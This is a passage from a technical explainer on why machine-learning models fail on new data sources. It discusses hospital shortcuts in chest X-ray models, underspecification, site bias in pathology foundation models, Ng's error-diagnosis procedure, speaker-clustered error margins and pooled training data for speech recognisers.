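The Topcon OCT machine scans the eye in 128 slices about 47 micrometres apart, and the Spectralis uses 49 slices 120 micrometres apart. The Spectralis images also have higher contrast and show the choroid, the tissue underneath the retina, more clearly. That helps a specialist, but De Fauw and colleagues think it led the network to find extra layers. The call-centre speech recogniser failed in a similar way on 16 kHz audio.

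Software and scanner settings also make images differ. A CT scanner measures X-rays passing through the body at many angles, and a computer reconstructs the slices from these measurements. The operator can choose a sharp reconstruction, which brings out both edges and noise, or a smooth one, which suppresses both, so a single scan can produce two images with quite different textures. A lower dose of X-rays makes the image grainier. In ordinary MRI, brightness has no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have different values on two machines.

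In pathology, many of the differences arise before the slide is scanned. A technician cuts a thin slice of tissue and stains it, usually with one dye that turns cell nuclei purple and another that turns most of the rest pink. The colours depend on the thickness of the slice, the batch of dye and how long the slice stays in it. The scanner's lamp, sensor and colour processing then change them further. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) also lists surgical technique among the differences between medical centres.

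Operators position the patient, choose the area to scan and decide which machine to use. These choices often depend on how ill the patient is. Someone too unstable to go to the radiology department gets an X-ray in bed from a portable machine, so the look of a portable X-ray is evidence of serious illness. A model can learn to use that evidence instead of the signs of disease.

### How a chest X-ray model used the hospital as a clue

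Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled with pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in Indiana.

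The researchers trained one model on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at each of these two hospitals for testing and used the Indiana images only to test the pneumonia models.

The models were scored by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

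| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on data from one hospital did worse at the other hospital than at its own. Neither did clearly worse on the Indiana images than at its own hospital, but only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, so the test could have missed a fairly large drop in performance.

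In the bottom row, the model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were scored separately. It did no better within either hospital than the model trained there alone.

The extra accuracy comes from comparing images across hospitals. Roughly 92% of the pneumonia images in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A model that recognises the hospital can put most pairs of images in the right order without using the lungs. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking each image only by its hospital's pneumonia rate.

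The researchers also trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai's and 95.6% of Indiana's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the token would have left plenty of other clues.

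Bayes' rule shows how strongly the hospital can affect the result. If pneumonia looks the same at both hospitals, the odds that a patient has it are

$$\frac{P(\text{pneumonia} \mid \text{image})}{P(\text{no pneumonia} \mid \text{image})} = \frac{P(\text{lung findings} \mid \text{pneumonia})}{P(\text{lung findings} \mid \text{no pneumonia})} \times \frac{P(\text{pneumonia at this hospital})}{P(\text{no pneumonia at this hospital})}$$

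The last fraction is about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH. If two images show identical lungs, the model therefore gives the one that looks as if it came from Mount Sinai odds about 43 times as high as the one that looks as if it came from NIH. This makes predictions more accurate as long as every image comes from these two hospitals, so the model learns to do it in ordinary training. At a third hospital, the model multiplies by a number that has nothing to do with the patients there. Even at Mount Sinai, the clue is of little use to doctors, because they already know which hospital they work in.

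A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. To test whether unequal disease rates cause a model to use the hospital an image came from as a shortcut, Zech and colleagues built five training sets from the same two hospitals. Each set had 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of pneumonia cases between the hospitals varied.

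| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model scored higher on data from the hospitals that supplied its training set as the gap between their disease rates widened. The evidence that this gap hurt its performance at other hospitals is weaker. Its scores on the Indiana data were lower with all four unequal training sets than with equal disease rates, but the Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the margins of error overlap heavily.

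In the main experiment, the model trained on both hospitals had the best Indiana score of the three, so adding a second hospital probably did no harm. But trusting its pooled test score of 0.931 would have been dangerous. When set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the model flagged 29% of the images without pneumonia in the pooled test and 77% in Indiana.

Some of the difference in disease rates came from labelling. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from the radiologists' reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility, while the other two sites used stricter labels. The patients also differed. Most of Mount Sinai's images were portable X-rays of inpatients, and all of Indiana's were of outpatients.

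Building a model for a single hospital does not remove the problem. A network trained on Mount Sinai's portable X-rays correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. The researchers noticed this only after looking through the images by hand.

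Other shortcuts may work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and these tubes appear in many of the NIH images labelled with a collapsed lung. A network could learn to find the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It might then do well in tests at other hospitals but miss collapsed lungs in emergency department patients who do not have a tube yet. Testing the network on untreated patients would expose this problem.

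### Equal test scores, different results on a new camera

The hospital shortcut is systematic because any network trained on the same unbalanced data can reduce its training error by learning it. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied failures that depend partly on chance. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

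One of their experiments used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs of the back of the eye. The training photographs were taken in the United States and India with four types of camera. The researchers trained the model ten times, changing only the random seed, the number used to generate some of the model's starting values. They then tested all ten versions on 3,712 photographs from the standard test set and 287 from a fifth type of camera.

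The AUCs of the ten versions varied more on the new camera than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs from the new camera does not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the versions had almost identical calibration on each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 30% chance of disease have it.

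This result, from one new camera and 287 photographs, shows that the seed matters but gives little evidence of how much it matters to patients. D'Amour and colleagues found larger effects with everyday photographs when they trained a standard image classifier 50 times with different seeds. On the usual test, its accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the usual test did not reliably predict how well it would do on the pixelated pictures compared with the others.

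A larger training set did not remove this variation. The researchers repeated the experiment with models first trained on a collection of about 300 million images. Accuracy averaged 86.2% on the usual test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 46.2% on pictures with altered contrast, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

The random seed used in training may also affect how accurate a model is for different groups of patients. Among ten versions of a model for skin conditions, trained with different seeds, accuracy on one skin type varied somewhat more than chance would predict (p = 0.03). The researchers found no clear effect for three other skin types and describe the result as exploratory.

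Underspecification also explains why the five copies of the segmentation network in the eye study produced conflicting maps of each Spectralis scan. The copies differed only in their starting values and the order of their training examples. They agreed on clear structures in Topcon scans because the training data determined how to label those structures, but nothing in that data did so for Spectralis scans.

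Underspecification and shortcuts call for different remedies. Removing the hospital shortcut makes a model less accurate on the hospitals it was trained on, as the drop from 0.899 to 0.739 in Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests. When the training procedure is underspecified, there may be a model that works on all five cameras and scores just as well on the usual test as one that doesn't. To find it, the developers need some information about the fifth camera or a rule built into training. More photographs from the first four cameras may not help.

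### Whether newer models still pick up the scanner or the hospital

Training a model on scans from several makes of machine does not guarantee equal accuracy on all of them. In *AI-enabled multi-disease OCT segmentation*, Pacheco, Linderman and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 505 scans of healthy eyes from Heidelberg and Zeiss machines, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eyes with swelling caused by diabetes. They report a median error in the thickness of the central retina of 9 micrometres (2.9%) on Heidelberg scans and 28 micrometres (7.5%) on Zeiss scans. Their abstract calls the model "device-agnostic", which seems too strong given this gap. Because both makes were in the training data, the result also doesn't show how the network would perform on a third.

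Many recent systems start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, usually without labels. The model turns each image into a long list of numbers called a representation. A hospital or company can train a small classifier on these representations with relatively few labelled cases. If the representations include information about which hospital an image came from as well as about the disease, the classifier can learn the same kind of shortcut as Zech and colleagues' network.

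Pathology models usually encode which hospital an image came from. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten publicly available models and found that all ten strongly represented the medical centre. The centre was easier to predict from a model's representation than the type of cancer was. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later test of prostate cancer models, reports that De Jong and colleagues could predict the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one of the ten models.

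De Jong and colleagues also introduced a robustness index. It compares how often an image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar representations, show the same tissue or cancer with how often they come from the same centre. An index above 1.0 means that biology influences the representations more than the preparation and scanning of the slide. Only one of the ten models, Virchow2, scored above 1.0.

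A model's representation can contain information about the hospital without the classifier using it. In Zech and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on data with equal disease rates across hospitals did about as well in Indiana (0.732) as at its own hospitals (0.739), although its training images must have contained the same clues to the hospital as the other models' images. The risk that a classifier will use these clues is greatest when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the labelled cases, for example when most of the cancer slides come from one centre and most of the healthy tissue from another. De Jong and colleagues did find an effect on diagnosis, tracing classifiers' mistakes about cancer type to images of other types from the same centre.

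A larger comparison, PathoROB, covers 28 types of tissue and cancer from 34 medical centres. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, the 20 foundation models tested in PathoROB scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on a robustness index, and none was fully robust. (This index uses a different scale from the earlier one, so these scores can't be compared with the 1.0 above.) The researchers also tried standardising the colours of the slides and correcting the representations for differences between centres, but even together these methods did not eliminate the loss of accuracy at other centres.

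The evidence on whether larger training sets help is mixed. In the PathoROB comparison, models trained on more data tended to be more robust, with a correlation of 0.692. But the review *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that H0-mini, a small model trained to imitate a larger one, was more robust than larger models to changes of stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a study in which neither model size nor the scale of the training data reliably predicted robustness. These results may be consistent if variety matters more than quantity. A bigger collection often includes slides from more laboratories, but it can also consist of many slides from a few, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether quantity or variety made the models more robust.

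The same study contains the best evidence of good transfer. It compared scans of the same slides from several machines, so the patients, surgery and staining did not vary. The AUC stayed largely stable across scanners. Much of the difference between medical centres may therefore come from how laboratories prepare the slides, at least for the scanners in that study. This may not hold for radiology or eye scans, which have no slide that two machines could both scan.

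Calibration did change with the scanner, which can matter as much as the AUC in practice. Suppose a classifier flags every slide with a score above 0.5. On the old scanner, slides with cancer score between 0.6 and 0.9, and slides without cancer score between 0.1 and 0.4. A new scanner lowers every score by 0.3. The slides keep the same order, so the AUC is still perfect, but the classifier now misses every cancer that used to score 0.8 or less. The hospital could correct this by lowering the threshold, once it has enough labelled slides from the new scanner to notice the shift.

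## Splitting the data and finding the cause of the error

A model may have a high error rate on a new source because it memorised its training examples or never learned the task well, rather than because the source changed. In either of the first two cases, recordings from the new source may do little to fix the fault. In his talk on the rear-view mirror, Ng described a way to tell these causes apart, which starts with how the team divides its recordings.

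### Dividing the recordings

| Set | Recordings | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 49,980 of the 50,000 old hours | Adjusting the model's values |
| Training-dev | The other 20 old hours, chosen at random | Measuring the error on unseen recordings of a familiar kind |
| Dev | 5 hours from the mirror | Comparing models and choosing settings |
| Test | 5 hours from the mirror | Measuring the final result |

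Splitting the combined data at random would leave too few mirror recordings in the test set. They make up 10 of the 50,010 hours, so a random 5-hour test set would contain, on average, less than four seconds of them.

The dev set, like the test set, consists of recordings from the mirror, because the team may spend months trying to lower its error on the dev set. If the dev set came from the old recordings, the team could spend those months improving the recogniser on dictation and then find that it still fails in the car. Ng compares this to sending people to Oakland and then telling them you wanted them in San Francisco.

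*Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Ng's book of advice for engineering teams, gives a second reason. If the dev and test sets come from the same distribution and the test error is much higher than the dev error, the team has fitted its choices too closely to the dev set and needs more dev data. If they come from different distributions, the test recordings might also be harder, or just different, and the team can't easily tell which of these causes explains the gap.

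It is also best to keep each speaker in only one of the four sets. When the same driver is in the dev and test sets, settings tuned to that driver's voice make the test error look too low. When the training-dev set shares its speakers with the training set, unfamiliar voices first affect the error in the mirror recordings, and the team may wrongly attribute the added error to the car.

### Reading the errors in order

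The team measures human error, then the model's error on the training, training-dev and dev sets, and looks at how much the error rises at each step. The first and last rows below are examples from Ng's talk. The middle row comes from his course lecture *bias and variance with mismatched data distributions* and describes a model that classifies cat pictures, a task on which people make almost no mistakes.

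| Problem | Human | Training | Training-dev | Dev | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data mismatch | 1% | 2% | 2.1% | 10% | 7.9 points |
| Overfitting | about 0% | 1% | 9% | 10% | 8 points |
| Underfitting | 1% | 10% | 10.1% | 10.2% | 9 points |

In the first row, the model's error rate is one percentage point higher than people's, even on recordings it was trained on. The error rate rises another 0.1 points on new recordings of the same kind. The remaining 7.9 points appear only on recordings from the mirror, so Ng attributes them to data mismatch.

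The dev error is about 10% in every row, so you can't identify the problem from it alone. The training error is also similar in the first two rows (2% and 1%), so only the training-dev error distinguishes them.

More of the old recordings would help the overfitted model, which does badly even on unseen examples of the same kind. Regularisation or stopping the training earlier might help too. The underfitted model gets 10% wrong on examples it has trained on, so it needs to be larger, train for longer or have a different design. To fix data mismatch, the team needs to collect or simulate training data that resemble the mirror recordings.

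A model can have more than one of these problems. In one of Ng's examples, a model has 10% error on the training set, 11% on the training-dev set and 20% on the dev set, on a task where humans make almost no errors. That model has both underfitting and data mismatch. Ng's procedure deals with the training error first, then the training-dev error, then the dev error.

The human error rate matters most when the model's error rates are close together. Suppose the model gets 8% wrong on its training data and 10% wrong on unseen data of the same kind. If people get 7.5% wrong, the model has learned its training data about as well as can be expected, and the 2-point increase on unseen data is the larger problem. If people get only 1% wrong, the training error is the larger problem.

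For speech, a team can measure human error by having a second person transcribe the clips and scoring the result against the reference transcripts. For medical images, Ng would use the error of a group of experts who discuss each case (0.5% in his example) rather than that of a typical doctor (1%). He wants to estimate the lowest possible error, which can't be higher than the best group's error.

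### When the new recordings are simply harder

Mismatch may not account for all 7.9 points. Engine noise may have drowned out part of the speech, which would make the mirror recordings harder for any recogniser, however well trained. More car data would not remove that part of the error, so a team that attributes the whole gap to mismatch will expect too much improvement from adding it.

One correction is to measure human error on both sources. Ng's lecture gives illustrative figures of 4% on general speech and 6% on mirror speech. If a recogniser's error rises from 10% on the training-dev set to 12% on the mirror recordings, it rises by the same 2 points as human error, so there may be no mismatch.

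The error can also fall from one set to the next. In another example from the lecture, the recogniser gets 10% wrong on unseen general speech and 6% wrong on mirror speech. It already does as well as people on mirror speech, but makes two and a half times as many errors as they do on general speech.

People and models don't always make errors on the same recordings. The 2018 call-centre recogniser got almost every word wrong on 16 kHz dictation that a person would have found clear. The human error rate gives a rough idea of how much of the speech is recoverable, but a similar model trained on the new source is a better guide to what the team could achieve.

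Let $e(A,B)$ be the error of a model trained on source $A$ and tested on source $B$. The increase in error when the model moves from $A$ to $B$ has two parts:

$$e(A,B) - e(A,A) = \underbrace{[e(A,B) - e(B,B)]}_{\text{mismatch}} + \underbrace{[e(B,B) - e(A,A)]}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

The 2018 experiments by Narayanan and colleagues provide all three errors. Their model trained on voice search and dictation had a word error rate (WER) of 10.5% on voice search and 54.9% on YouTube, where the model trained on YouTube had 15.9%. So

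$$54.9 - 10.5 = (54.9 - 15.9) + (15.9 - 10.5)$$

Of the 44.4-point increase, 39.0 points are mismatch and 5.4 are difficulty.

This split is approximate because the two models had different amounts of training data, about 34,000 hours for voice search and dictation and 117,000 for YouTube. A YouTube model trained on 34,000 hours would probably have had an error above 15.9%, which would move some of the 39.0 points from mismatch to difficulty. On the other hand, both recognisers used the same language model, whose sources included search queries and dictated texts. This may have made the YouTube recogniser less accurate on YouTube's wording, in which case some of the 5.4 points counted as difficulty are due to mismatch. Neither effect seems likely to change the main result.

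The same calculation in the opposite direction shows that a small increase in error can hide a mismatch. The YouTube model had an error of 15.9% on YouTube and 16.3% on voice search, an increase of only 0.4 points. But the model trained on voice search and dictation had an error of 10.5% on voice search, so the mismatch added 5.8 points. The increase was small because voice search is easier than YouTube.

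For the eye scanner, retraining with Spectralis scans brought the error down to about its level on the original machine, so practically all of the increase was due to data mismatch.

A team with only 10 hours of recordings from the mirror can't train a good model on them alone. It can fine-tune the old model on some of the recordings and test it on the rest. If the error falls from 10% to 7%, mismatch caused about 3 points of the original error. It may also have caused some of the remaining error, which a few hours of recordings can't remove.

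Statistical methods can divide an increase in error further. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits it into three parts: more hard cases of a kind seen in training, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. If the change in how inputs relate to outcomes accounts for much of the increase, the team should probably check its labelling rules before recording more data. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) adds confidence intervals to this kind of analysis. But its method assumes that the inputs from the two sources overlap, and it can handle images and text only after another program has reduced them to a short list of features. It therefore suits tables of patient records better than raw scans from two very different machines.

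### Listening to a hundred errors

Even if mismatch accounts for all 7.9 points, the team still doesn't know whether the engine, the microphone or the street names caused it. Ng recommends listening to about 100 dev examples that the model got wrong and noting the likely causes of each error in a spreadsheet. The team will usually find new causes to add as it listens. One error can have several causes, so the percentages for the causes can add up to more than 100%.

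The share of errors in a category limits how much fixing that category can help. If 5% of the errors involve street names and the overall error is 10%, a perfect solution for street names would lower it only to 9.5%. In Ng's example, a classifier mistakes dogs for cats and a colleague wants to spend a month on the problem. Looking through 100 images first, at a minute each, would take less than two hours.

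In a sample of 100 errors, the estimated share due to a common cause has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is enough to rank a cause with 43% of the errors above one with 8%, but not to choose between 43% and 50%. Ng considers about 20 errors enough for a rough idea of the main causes and 50 enough for a good one. For long recordings, it makes more sense to sample individual wrong or missing words than whole recordings, since almost every five-minute recording will contain at least one.

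These counts don't prove what caused the errors. Engine noise might be audible in 80% of the failed clips and also in 80% of the clips the recogniser got right. The team can check this by going through some of the correct clips, or by comparing the error rate in a parked car with the rate on a motorway. If the old recordings include some from cars, Ng suggests comparing the model's error on car clips it has trained on with its error on car clips in the training-dev set. A low error on the training clips and a high error on the training-dev clips would suggest that more car recordings will help.

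Some of the errors will turn out to be mistakes in the reference transcripts. If these account for 0.6 percentage points, they matter little when the total error is 10%, but they make up almost a third of it at 2%. Ng advises correcting the dev and test sets in the same way so that they stay comparable. Checking only the clips marked as errors makes the model look better than it is, because clips where it agrees with a wrong transcript still count as correct.

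Listening can't always reveal which part of the recogniser failed. For systems that use a beam search, Ng's book describes a test that compares the model's score for the correct transcript with its score for the transcript the system produced. If the correct one scores higher, the search missed it, and keeping more candidates in the beam may help. Otherwise the model's probabilities are at fault, and a better search won't fix the error. The team should also check the audio that reaches the recogniser, in case an earlier component has removed some of the speech.

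### What five hours of test speech can show

At 150 words a minute, 5 hours of speech contain 45,000 words. If the WER is 10% and each word is right or wrong independently of the others, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{45{,}000}} \approx 0.0014$$

or 0.14 percentage points. The usual 95% margin is about twice that, so the result would be 10% give or take 0.3 points.

But errors by the same speaker go together. A driver with an unfamiliar accent or a noisy car will cause errors throughout a recording. Suppose the 5 hours come from 20 drivers, with 15 minutes each, and that the standard deviation of their error rates is 5 points. With $K$ drivers, $N$ words, an overall error rate $p$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ between drivers, the standard error is roughly

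$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The first term gives $5/\sqrt{20}$, or 1.1 points, and the second adds almost nothing. The margin is 2.2 points either way, about eight times as wide as the simple calculation gave. Recording the same 20 drivers for ten times as long would hardly change it. Splitting the same 5 hours of speech among 80 drivers, at a little under four minutes each, would cut the standard error from 1.1 to about 0.6 points.

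In *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?*, Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues (1998) similarly recommended testing a handwriting recogniser with an error rate of about 1% on at least 10,000 independent characters, for example 100 from each of 100 writers.

Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, developed a way to include the correlation in the margin of error. Applied to the mirror, it works like this:

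1. A program draws 20 drivers at random from the 20 in the test set, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. It computes the error rate over all the recordings of the drivers it drew.
3. It repeats both steps about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

On recordings of meetings, Liu and Peng compared two recognisers that differed by 1.80 points. The standard error of the difference was 0.067 points when they resampled single utterances and 0.153 when they resampled speakers. In a simulation with groups of 30 strongly correlated utterances, 95% intervals that ignored the correlation contained the true difference only 41% of the time. If the recordings have no speaker labels, *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a version of the method that infers the groups.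 With only 20 drivers, any of these intervals will be rough.

The difference between two models' error rates on the same recordings is usually more precise than either error rate, because a difficult driver raises both rates. If the improvement from one model to the other has a standard deviation of 1 point across drivers, the average improvement has a standard error of 0.22 points, and the team can detect an improvement of about half a point.

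Ng's book says a dev set of 10,000 examples gives a good chance of detecting an improvement of 0.1 points. That seems too optimistic unless the two models give nearly identical answers. If exactly one of them is right on 2% of the examples, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points, which is larger than the improvement.

Five hours are plenty for the original diagnosis. With a margin of 2.2 points, the 7.9-point increase could be anywhere from about 6 to 10 points, which would still be far larger than the other increases.

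### Whether to train on some of the 10 hours

In his 2016 talk, Ng used all 10 hours for the dev and test sets. In his 2018 book, he recommends putting about half of such scarce data into the training set. For a navigation app with 20,000 recordings of street addresses and 500,000 of other speech, he suggests training on all the other speech and 10,000 of the address recordings, and splitting the rest between the dev and test sets.

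Following that advice for the mirror would leave 2.5 hours for each of the dev and test sets. With 15 minutes per driver, the test set would have 10 drivers, and its margin of error would grow from 2.2 to 3.1 points. The possible gain is larger, since fine-tuning on 10 hours of telephone speech cut one Google model's error by more than a third. If the mirror error is well above both human error and the acceptable error for the product, training on some of the recordings is probably worth the loss of precision. If the recogniser is already close to its target, a precise measurement is more useful to the team than a small improvement.

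Testing the model on the mirror clips it trained on also helps with the diagnosis. If it still does badly on them, the clips may be too noisy or may have had too little influence on the training. Five hours added to 49,980 are only one part in 10,000, so the model may learn little from them unless the team gives them extra weight or fine-tunes on them separately.

A team with very few speakers could use cross-validation to get more from its dev set. It would divide the 20 dev drivers into five groups of four, train on four groups and measure the error on the fifth, then repeat this until it has held out each group once. It would exclude the drivers in the test set, because the final error rate should come from people whose recordings have not influenced any of the team's choices.

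## Choosing training data and training methods that carry over

A team that has traced its errors to data mismatch has to change either the training data or the training method. To improve speech recognition in the rear-view mirror, it could buy more recordings of dictation and search queries, look for other kinds of speech, mix engine noise into the clips it already has, or use a training method meant to make the model ignore where a clip came from. The evidence is strongest for adding other kinds of real speech, but even a very varied collection can lack something that matters on the new device.

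### More kinds of data

In 2018, Narayanan and colleagues trained one speech recogniser on 162,000 hours of audio from six domains. Of these, 117,000 hours came from YouTube and the rest from dictation, voice search, other searches, smart speakers and call centres. The table compares this pooled model with the best of the team's three narrower models on each test. None of the models was trained on telephone conversations.

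| Test audio | Best narrower model | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| Voice search | 10.5% | 10.2% |
| Dictation | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| Call centre | 20.4% | 16.4% |
| YouTube | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Telephone conversations (not in training) | 24.2% | 20.9% |

Pooling cost almost nothing on the familiar domains. It helped most on call-centre audio, which had only about 1,000 training hours of its own.

The pooled model also did better than the others on telephone conversations, but it made about 55% more errors than a model trained on just 700 hours of such conversations, which had an error rate of 13.5%. The pooled model had trained on more than 200 times as much speech.

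A year later, Narayanan and colleagues pooled 288,000 hours of audio from voice search, smart-speaker commands, telephone speech and YouTube. The model they trained on it had the same RNN-T design as the recogniser trained on 56,000 hours of voice search.

| Test audio | Domain in the pool? | Voice search only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice search | Yes | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| Telephone, short segments | Yes | 17.5% | 7.9% |
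| YouTube | Yes | 69.1% | 12.0% |
| Synthesised audiobook | No | 49.0% | 4.7% |
| Call-centre conversations | No | 58.0% | 34.7% |

The last two rows matter most for a new product. Pooling nearly solved the problem on the audiobook, even though the average training clip in every domain was only four to six seconds long. On the call-centre recordings, however, the pooled model still left out 26.5 of every 100 words, probably because these calls are long and contain much longer pauses than the training clips. Testing only on the audiobook would not have revealed this failure. Adding random state passing reduced the error on these calls to 25.4%.

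Both pooled models also had more hours of training data than the narrower ones, so these results don't separate variety from quantity. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021) come closer to separating the two in *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR*. They trained the same type of model on each of five public collections and on all five together, then tested the models on social media videos, which were not in any of the collections. For comparison, they also trained a model on 5,000 hours of such videos.

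| Training data | Hours | Clean videos | Noisy videos | Hardest videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text read aloud | 82 | 66.3% | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| Volunteers reading single sentences | 693 | 65.4% | 70.5% | 73.5% |
| Telephone calls | 2,300 | 28.8% | 33.8% | 44.7% |
| Audiobooks | 960 | 28.5% | 37.6% | 50.3% |
| TED talks | 452 | 24.1% | 32.0% | 44.1% |
| All five | 4,500 | 16.0% | 22.4% | 32.9% |
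| Social-media videos | 5,000 | 14.6% | 19.1% | 27.9% |

A model trained on all five collections together, with about as many hours of speech as the model trained on videos, came within 1.4 points of it when the sound was clean and within 5 points on the hardest videos. The kind of speech mattered more than the number of hours. Training on 452 hours of TED talks worked better than training on 2,300 hours of telephone calls in all three tests.

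It is hard to predict which kind of variety will help. Agarwal and Zesch (2020), in *Robustness of end-to-end Automatic Speech Recognition Models*, compared German speech collections. One had 4,850 speakers, but they read the same sentences so often that its 321 hours contained only 24 hours of distinct text. Another had 233 hours of distinct text from about five speakers. A model trained on the first had error rates of 44% and 55% on other collections, while one trained on the second had 68% and 85%. Agarwal and Zesch concluded that having many speakers matters more than having many different sentences.

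But Common Voice, the collection with many voices, was also the larger one, and the model trained on its English version (the "volunteers" row in the table above) did very badly on videos. Many voices are evidently not enough if everyone reads short sentences into a microphone. The mirror team would do better to list how speech in a car differs from its existing recordings and look for data that cover those differences, such as spontaneous requests, distant microphones and place names.

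The team also has to decide how often to draw from each domain in the pool during training. Telephone speech made up only 4,000 of Google's 288,000 hours, so the researchers tried drawing equally often from all four domains, which used each telephone clip about 14 times as often. The model overfitted to the telephone clips, and its error on telephone speech was 11.9%, compared with 8.7% when they drew clips in proportion to the size of each domain. The team would probably see the same problem if it drew as often from the 5 hours recorded on the mirror as from the 49,980 old hours.

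### More hours

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts from the internet. To measure the effect of dataset size, the researchers trained one medium-sized model on the whole collection and others on smaller samples of it. The English figures below are averages over 12 test collections, and none of the models were trained on those collections' own training sets.

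| Training hours | English WER | WER across other languages |
|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5% | 92.4% |
| 6,811 | 19.6% | 72.7% |
| 13,621 | 14.4% | 56.6% |
| 27,243 | 12.3% | 45.0% |
| 54,486 | 10.9% | 36.4% |
| 681,070 | 9.9% | 29.2% |

About 65% of the collection is English speech with English transcripts, and the rest is other languages or translation. So the 54,486-hour sample probably contains about 35,000 hours of transcribed English speech.

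The first doubling removed 36% of the English errors, and the doubling from 27,243 to 54,486 hours removed 11%. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 and removed only 9%, or less than 3% per doubling. Radford and colleagues suggest that the model may be close to human accuracy on these tests, or that it may be too small or too briefly trained to benefit from so much data.

In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with an open collection of English web audio. Increasing the data from about 50,000 hours to a million, while keeping the total amount of training the same, reduced the error by 2.1 points on short clips and 0.6 points on long recordings. The model they trained was very small, with 74 million parameters, so a larger one might have gained more.

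Neither experiment shows that 50,000 hours are enough for every recogniser. Both samples came from varied web audio, while Google's 56,000 hours were all voice search. Radford and colleagues' model had an average error rate of 10.9% on collections it had never trained on, and Google's had 69.1% on YouTube. The tests and designs differed, but those differences seem very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

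More hours of recordings are likely to help when data are scarce. Comparing across languages, Radford and colleagues estimate that error halves with every 16-fold increase in a language's training data. A system trained on 500 hours of Welsh should therefore improve much more from the same number of added hours than one trained on 50,000 hours of English.

More hours from a mixed source also bring in rare cases, which more hours of dictation recorded in quiet offices would not. If one hour of web audio in 10,000 comes from a moving car, a 54,000-hour sample has about 5 hours of it and the full collection has 68. The improvement for drivers would hardly change an average over 12 standard tests.

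### Effective robustness

A model that does better on its usual test usually does better on new data too. A new recogniser with a lower error rate in the car may just be better at recognising speech in general, and may still lose as much accuracy as before between its usual test and the car. Effective robustness distinguishes this general improvement from an improvement specific to new conditions.

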